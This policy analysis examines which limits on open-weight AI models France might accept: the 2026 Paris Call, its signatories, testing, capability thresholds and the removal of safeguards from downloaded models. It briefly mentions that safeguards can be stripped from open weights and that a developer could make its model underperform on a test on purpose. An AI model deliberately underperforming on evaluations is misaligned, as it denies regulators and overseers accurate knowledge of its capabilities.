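Filtering the data suits specialised biology, which most users never need. It suits cybersecurity much less, because a model must understand software flaws to write and repair software well. Researchers can make safeguards slower and more expensive to remove, but no known method reliably stops a skilled attacker. Testing an altered model is probably the most useful step, since it shows what the public would receive. None of the first three steps prevents publication, so they are compatible with the second half of the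 clause.

If tests show that a model without its safeguards could help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer can either remove the danger by keeping the weights private or preserve the benefits of openness by releasing them. The signatories did not agree on which should come first. The EU's code of practice, which Mistral agreed to sign in July 2025, is stricter than what the French government negotiated sixteen months later, because it rules out releasing such a model if users could easily strip its safeguards.

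The developers' promise on shutdowns has a similar gap. They commit to mechanisms for stopping model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Without those three words no developer of open models could honestly have signed, but they also mean that the promise covers much less once the weights are public. The same is true of other parts of the text:

| Subject | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
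|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | The developer can still fix or withhold the model | Anyone can test it, but existing copies stay as they are |
| Shutdown | The developer can stop every authorised copy | It can stop only its own service |
| Monitoring new capabilities | Possible on the developer's servers | Possible only for its own service |
| Incident reports | The developer can consult its own records | It depends on users, authorities and the press |
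| Safeguard removal | The developer can filter data, strengthen safeguards and test an altered version | It can warn users and ask websites to take down altered copies |

Mistral signed eleven days after publishing the weights of Large 4, so it was already in the right-hand column for that model. Hugging Face, which also signed, could remove altered copies from its site, which would make them harder for casual users to find. But safety researchers use such copies to study what a model can do without its safeguards, and the clause is also meant to protect their work.

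The clause did bring France a diplomatic gain. In June, Arthur Mensch had accused American rivals of using fear of AI to protect their monopolies. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a text that recognises the benefits of open weights. Mistral and Hugging Face conceded in return that safeguard removal is a risk. However, the clause does not mention competition or independence from American suppliers among the benefits, and these had been two of France's main arguments for open models.

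### Who signed and who stayed out

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states and ten companies. The list that the Dutch government published on 10 November has nine of each:

| | First list | Changes in the Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
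| Companies | Mistral AI, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | Omits Sakana AI |

According to the Canadian page, the declaration was open to new endorsements, which accounts for the extra states. Neither government explains why Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that had signed a memorandum with Current AI that spring, is missing from the Dutch list. The text also changed slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

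France's first five partners had all signed the September call. In Paris, France also won over Britain and Japan, two important countries that had not. Britain had said it rejected the February 2025 statement because it contained too little on national security, and its signature in Paris lends some support to that explanation. Germany, Spain and the European Commission signed in September but are on neither Paris list.

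The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, so Macron overstated the result when he claimed to have obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone). Of these absences, China's most weakens the clause on open weights. DeepSeek and Zhipu, both Chinese, publish models that score higher than Large 4 on general ability, and neither company has acknowledged anything about safeguard removal under the Paris Call. If Mistral alone delayed a model to strengthen its safeguards, attackers could download a Chinese one instead.

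### CeSIA's criticism

The Paris safety organisation CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, Stanciuc reported the next day. The complaint seems fair, since the signatories set no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no penalties. The text also contained no red lines, although CeSIA and others had called on governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, then seven weeks away.

Other safety organisations supported the text, including SaferAI, which is also French, and LawZero, led by Yoshua Bengio, both of which are on the Canadian list. They could reasonably prefer a weak declaration to none, particularly if it leads to shared tests and published results. That will depend on work the signatories had only just promised to start.

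The French government is not known to have answered CeSIA. In his post on the day of the meeting, Macron had described security as "garantie par l'engagement de chacun" (guaranteed by everyone's commitment), which fairly describes a voluntary text but doesn't answer critics who want enforcement. He could have given a better reply by citing the AI Act, which already requires evaluation and incident reports for models with systemic risk on the EU market and lets the Commission fine companies that refuse to comply. The declaration's weakness matters more for companies and countries outside the Act's reach, and for shutdown mechanisms, which are not among the Act's four additional duties for systemic-risk models.

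### *Protéger sans empêcher*

Also in November, Macron received the report *Protéger sans empêcher* ("Protecting without preventing"), which proposed evaluating consumer generative AI systems before they reach the public. The government does not have to follow this advice.

The proposal concerns finished systems, which fits France's 2023 position that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying models. The evaluation would naturally apply to a chatbot like Mistral's, but not obviously to weights that Mistral uploads, because they are not yet a consumer product. A company that built an app on those weights would need the evaluation, but a person who ran them at home would not. France would also have difficulty introducing such a rule alone, because the AI Act is meant to set the same rules for the whole EU market.

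### Compared with February 2025

These are the main differences between the two French texts and the September call:

| | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | September call, 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 20 states and the European Commission | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list |
| Dangers named | Information integrity | AI systems that evade tests and break into other systems | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
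| Testing | No commitment | Mandatory, before deployment | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| International oversight | No new body | Governments should explore one | Possible mechanism for sharing incidents |
| Open models | A focus, within each country's rules | Not mentioned | Benefits to preserve, with safeguard removal as a risk |

France's position changed most in what it was willing to say about the dangers of AI. In 2025 the safety paragraph of the AI Action Summit statement mentioned only one specific risk. In 2026 France signed a text about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, subjects that its own AI Commission had treated as mostly hypothetical or manageable two years earlier. It also accepted that developers have responsibilities during training and internal use, before anyone builds an application.

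The 2026 text that France signed was more specific than the 2025 one but had far fewer signatories. China and India both signed in 2025 (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025), but neither signed in 2026. The United States signed neither text.

France's position on open models changed less. In 2025 it presented them as part of the solution and mentioned no risk. In 2026 it acknowledged the risk but still defended open models, and it set no capability level above which a company should not publish its weights. Both texts are voluntary, and Mistral could have published Large 4 as it did under either one.

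## Which limits on open general-purpose models France might accept

France's votes and signatures provide much evidence about which light limits it would accept, but very little about severe ones. The table lists the limits from lightest to most severe.

| Limit on open models | What France has done | Cost to Mistral | Likely French answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Proposed model cards in 2023, voted for the AI Act in 2024 | Staff time | Yes, almost certainly |
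| Testing before release | Voted for evaluation of models with systemic risk, signed softer wording in 2026 | Some weeks of delay | Yes for the largest models, unclear if a failed test blocks release |
| Safeguards that are hard to remove | Signed a text in which developers acknowledge the problem | Moderate for a duty to try, very high for a duty to succeed | Probably yes to a duty to try |
| No open weights above a capability threshold | Has not voted for or signed one | From nothing to very high, depending on the threshold | Unknown |
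| Open release of narrow models only | Has bought from and invested in a company that publishes general ones | Its main selling point | Almost certainly no |

### Documentation

France can hardly object to documentation requirements, since it proposed model cards itself. Mistral also already bears most of the cost of documentation. The AI Act exempts some open models from technical documentation, but inno3's *Open Source et IA* finds that the wording reflects a narrow view of open source. The licence of Mistral Large 4 probably falls outside that view.

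A future law could vary the duty according to a model's openness, though France has not proposed this. On 29 May 2026 in Paris, under the French presidency of the G7, digital ministers approved a "Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language", which the Open Source Initiative had spent three months preparing with them. The ministers agreed that openness "is a spectrum", with weights under a restricted licence at one end and fully open models at the other. The AI Act instead applies a yes-or-no test of openness. If legislators adopted the spectrum, they could require more of Large 4 than of the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers released the training code and data.

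The French government's support for documentation requirements does not fully extend to training data. In January 2024 it fought for wording that protects trade secrets in the summary of training data. It would probably accept more documentation of how a model works and how it performed in tests, but resist requiring a full list of its training data.

### Testing before release

In voting for the AI Act, France supported compulsory evaluation, but only for models with systemic risk. Its position was less clear in autumn 2026, when it did not join the September call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and then signed the Paris Call, which supports outside evaluation "where appropriate". But in the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories of the Paris Call list the September call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. France was hosting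 the declaration and would probably have kept that reference out if it rejected compulsory testing in principle.

Testing also has support among people who want open models. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote in September that it was time to accelerate AI, not slow it down. Yet *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that he endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to place independent evaluators permanently inside AI companies. Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity centre for companies and public bodies, had a different reason for wanting tests. Its *Mythos et autres modèles-frontière* (2026) concludes that the improvement in Anthropic's Mythos model was probably real, subject to an independent European check. On that view, testing is part of independence, because Europeans should not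 have to take an American company's word for what its model can do.

How much the testing rule would hurt Mistral depends on which release it covers. If every developer had to finish testing before any launch, open and closed models would wait equally long. If the rule applied only to the publication of weights, open models would fall further behind. Mozilla estimated their lag at about four months, so a three-month test would increase it to about seven. Mistral's preview of Large 4 lasted 23 days, and a test of that length would have caused little delay. But Mistral kept training the model during the preview. If testers had needed a fixed version, Mistral would have had to give up those improvements or publish them later.

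France would very likely accept compulsory tests for the largest models, because it already has. It is much less certain that France would let a regulator forbid a model's publication after a bad result. The AI Act allows the Commission to ask for restrictions but does not require developers to get permission before publishing.

### Safeguards that are hard to remove

A law could require developers to try to make safeguards hard to remove, or it could require them to succeed. No known method reliably stops a skilled person from removing the safeguards of a downloaded model. In a submission on European open digital ecosystems, the Centre for Future Generations reports that thousands of variants without safeguards already circulate. For a dangerous model, requiring success would therefore effectively ban open release until researchers find a better method.

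A legal duty to try to prevent safeguard removal would fit the Paris Call's clause on such removal. Mistral has already promised more than that for models with systemic risk by signing the EU's code of practice. France would have little reason to oppose a duty that its national champion has accepted voluntarily.

But Mistral's customers might object. Security teams without Mistral's reduced-moderation version of Large 4 may download the ordinary one and loosen it themselves. Safeguards that kept criminals from doing this would also stop these teams. A law could let developers supply a less restricted version to vetted users, but defenders would then depend on the supplier again.

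### No open weights above a capability threshold

France has never voted for a rule that would keep weights private above some level of capability, or signed a text calling for one. Its position on thresholds in general has shifted, however. In 2023 it opposed having a stricter tier at all, but by 2025 it was arguing about the number of operations at which that tier should begin, which is easier to settle than whether to have one. But crossing the AI Act's threshold brings extra duties, while a capability limit on open weights would end open publication for models above it.

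Companies that publish weights dislike the idea of a threshold. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German developer Black Forest Labs, told Reuters that "arbitrary thresholds" would chill open innovation at or near the frontier. His company still signed the Paris Call, which contains no threshold.

What a threshold would cost Mistral depends on the level and on what legislators measure. Artificial Analysis's general index gives an idea, with the Chinese open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 at 32 points and Large 4 at 26:

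| Highest score allowed for open release | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 30 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 25 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A limit of 30 would have removed Mistral's strongest open competitors without affecting Mistral, so a French government could support it out of self-interest. But by Mistral's account, the Large 4 preview led all other models on one cybersecurity test, so a limit based on that test might have applied to Mistral first. Legislators would need a measure that is harder to manipulate than either score, since a developer could make its model do badly on purpose.

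A threshold tied to biological or chemical weapons would be easier for France to accept than one tied to general ability. The Paris Call names those weapons as a priority for evaluation, and few of Mistral's customers need a model that can help design them. But one voluntary declaration is weak evidence of how France would vote on a binding rule, and France would have more to lose from such a rule as Mistral caught up with its competitors.

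### Open release of narrow models only

The strictest limit would ban developers from publishing any general-purpose model but let them publish models made for one kind of task, such as reading medical scans. It would have made publishing Large 3 and Large 4 illegal.

A few French initiatives would fit within this limit, such as Anne Bouverot's "third way" of smaller specialised models and most of Current AI's projects. But neither Bouverot nor Current AI's founder proposed banning larger models, and ministers have spent three years defending the company that makes them.

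There is also a good argument against this limit unrelated to Mistral. Many of the biological design tools that worry safety researchers are narrow, so the limit would let developers publish them while banning a general model that can do little more than draft letters. A French government seems very unlikely to accept a limit so damaging and so poorly targeted.

### What French officials have said

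No French minister is known to have said publicly whether the state should ever ban developers from publishing a model's weights. The closest thing to an official position is the Paris Call's clause on safeguard removal, which leaves the question open.

Roland Lescure, the finance minister, came closest to the subject in September 2026, when Amodei urged leading developers to slow down and asked for an antitrust waiver so that they could work on safety together. Lescure told Reuters that "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place" was plainly in those developers' own interest. Loeve and colleagues reported that Mistral similarly accused unnamed incumbents of seeking "regulation designed to favour them over competitors". Lescure was talking about the pace of development, not open weights, but he would have even more reason for suspicion if companies that sell closed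 models asked governments to ban open ones.

Kristian Kersting, a German professor of AI, shared this suspicion. He called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. That is a fair objection to letting a few companies define danger and choose their own inspectors, but a weaker one to an EU rule, under which public officials would do both.

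Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI, defended existing law after the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June, saying that AI was not "the Wild West" and that Europe had a framework to keep it under control. RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) also reports her saying that the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence. If she considers the framework sufficient, she may see no need for new limits on open models, but she did not say so in the reported remarks.

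The French AI and Digital Council, which gives the government non-binding advice, has been more sceptical of warnings about dangerous models. Its paper *IA et cybersécurité* notes the context of marketing and enormous funding rounds in which companies talk about how dangerous their models would be in the wrong hands. *Dependence Day?*, published in June 2026, describes the American restriction as a further step towards normalising such cut-offs and argues for "increased and open European digital autonomy".

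ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, has written about the threat from generative AI without settling what to do about model weights. *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, published in February 2026 by its incident-response centre, CERT-FR, covers the misuse of existing generative models and attacks that corrupt a model's data. ANSSI is not known to have asked for a ban on open release above any level, and neither are INESIA, the evaluation institute, or the armed forces, which buy from Mistral. This does not mean they support unlimited release, since security bodies often give such advice in private.

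Members of parliament have mostly discussed AI as a question of industry, work and culture. When Le Hénanff appeared before the economic affairs committee in January 2026, its chairman, Stéphane Travert, introduced the subject as essential to prosperity and economic sovereignty, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026). At a hearing on new developments in AI, also recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the opening speaker listed jobs, the environment and copyright among people's fears. A report by the Sénat, the upper house, includes support for open source in its review of Europe's AI strategy. No deputy or senator is known to have proposed banning the release of general-purpose models' weights, and in 2024 the deputy Mireille Clapot complained that Mistral had stopped being open.

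### Protecting Mistral, or waiting for others to be bound

French policy has two possible explanations. One is that France will refuse any limit that binds its national champion. The other is that it will accept limits once they also bind American and Chinese developers, or once the security threat is clear.

The 2023 non-paper is the best evidence that France puts Mistral first. The government opposed binding duties soon after Mistral was founded, then criticised the compute threshold when Mistral's next models were likely to reach it. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment suspected a wider motive, writing that France had given frontier risks a lower priority to promote its own vision, which seemed partly designed to oppose the American and British focus on security. The two motives are compatible, because openness helped Mistral and also gave France a distinct diplomatic role.

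But France has not always done what Mistral wanted. In July 2025 Arthur Mensch requested a pause that would have included the duties for general-purpose models, but the delay France requested that November left them out. Those duties were already in force by then, which would have made a pause awkward, but a government that put Mistral first could still have asked for one. France also voted for an Act whose strictest duties probably now apply to Large 4. The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because by February 2024 the government had lost the allies it needed to block the law.

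The evidence that France accepts shared limits comes mainly from 2026, when Macron began to treat frontier models as a security risk and signed the Paris Call. However, the models that alarmed him were closed and American. Restricting them would not have hurt Mistral, so his alarm does not show what he would do about a dangerous French model with open weights.

Two other episodes count against this account. France opposed the upper tier Spain proposed in 2023, even though it would at first have applied mainly to American companies. The threat was clear to the governments behind the September 2026 call, which demanded testing for all developers. France still did not sign, though perhaps only because it preferred to write its own declaration.

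Across these episodes, France has accepted duties that Mistral could meet while still publishing its models, and has tried to keep them light. It has not accepted any rule that would stop Mistral from publishing a model. Nobody has yet put such a rule to a vote, so France might agree to one under enough pressure.

### What Paris cannot decide alone

The French government could not easily write its own law for open models, because the EU makes the rules. France needs at least three other countries to block an EU change it dislikes. If it wanted a strict threshold, it would have to persuade the Commission to propose one and most other EU governments to support it. Germany might be hard to persuade. Its digital ministry told Reuters in September that stopping AI development was unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty.

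National security is a partial exception, because the EU treaties leave it to each member state. If the French government learned that a Mistral model could help build a weapon, it might try to stop the model's release on national security grounds. It would have much less power over a foreign developer.

The Centre for Future Generations describes the open-weight field as dominated by Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. These would stay available if the EU forbade Mistral to publish its own models, which is the strongest practical objection to any limit that only France or the EU enforces. The objection would fail only if a European model had a dangerous ability that no public model had.

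American and Chinese policy could change which limits France would accept. In July 2026, about thirty companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging Washington not to impose general restrictions on open-weight models. Loupia (2026) reports in *Microsoft défend l'IA open-weight au moment où Washington envisage de nouvelles restrictions* that the administration was considering how to respond to accusations that Chinese laboratories had plundered American technology. China has left unclear whether its export controls will cover open frontier models, according to LeMagIT's *Contrôle à l’export*.

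If both countries restricted open models, France could no longer argue that a European limit would be pointless. But it would have a much stronger commercial reason to refuse one, because Mistral would become one of the few remaining suppliers of strong open weights and companies that had relied on DeepSeek would need a replacement.

### The 2027 presidential election

The constitution prevents Macron from seeking a third consecutive term in spring 2027. None of the main contenders to succeed him is known to have said whether developers should be free to publish the weights of the most capable models, and their records provide only a little evidence of their views.

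Gabriel Attal, a possible successor from Macron's own camp, was prime minister in early 2024 when France tried to delay the AI Act and then voted for it. He was carrying out Macron's policy, so this does not show what he would choose as president. Édouard Philippe, who declared his candidacy in 2024, stopped being prime minister in 2020, before open language models were a political issue. The National Rally on the far right and La France insoumise on the left have never governed, so neither has voted for France in the Council.

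A new president could change the instructions to French negotiators within weeks, but the reasons behind the current policy would take longer to change. Any successor would inherit the state's stake in Mistral, its contracts with the company and its dependence on American suppliers. A candidate who promised strict limits on open models would also have to explain what French ministries should use instead.

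### Events that would settle the question

Some prominent events would reveal little about which limits France would accept. If the Commission asked a Chinese laboratory to withdraw an open model, France would probably approve whether it cared about security or about Mistral's market share. Another voluntary declaration would also reveal little, unless it set a level above which developers must keep weights private. France could still endorse the September call, which Finland's president left open to other leaders. Signing would show that France accepts the word "mandatory" for tests, but not that it accepts a ban after a failed test.

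These events would say more:

| Event | If France puts Mistral first | If France accepts shared limits or reacts to a plain threat |
|---|---|---|
| EU governments vote on a ban on open weights above a capability threshold for all developers | France votes against, or asks for a level that spares Mistral | France votes in favour, even if Mistral is close to the level |
| The Commission asks Mistral to hold back or withdraw an open model after a bad evaluation | The government disputes the evaluation or defends the release | The government supports the request |
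| The United States and China restrict their own open models | France still opposes a European limit | France drops its main objection to one |
| Investigators trace a serious attack to an open model from any country | France asks for action only against the attacker | France also asks for limits on future releases |

A request against a Mistral model would be the clearest test of whether France accepts limits, because France would have to choose between the company and a law it voted for. France's vote on a threshold would be harder to interpret. A vote in favour would be the strongest evidence of acceptance if France could have blocked the rule.
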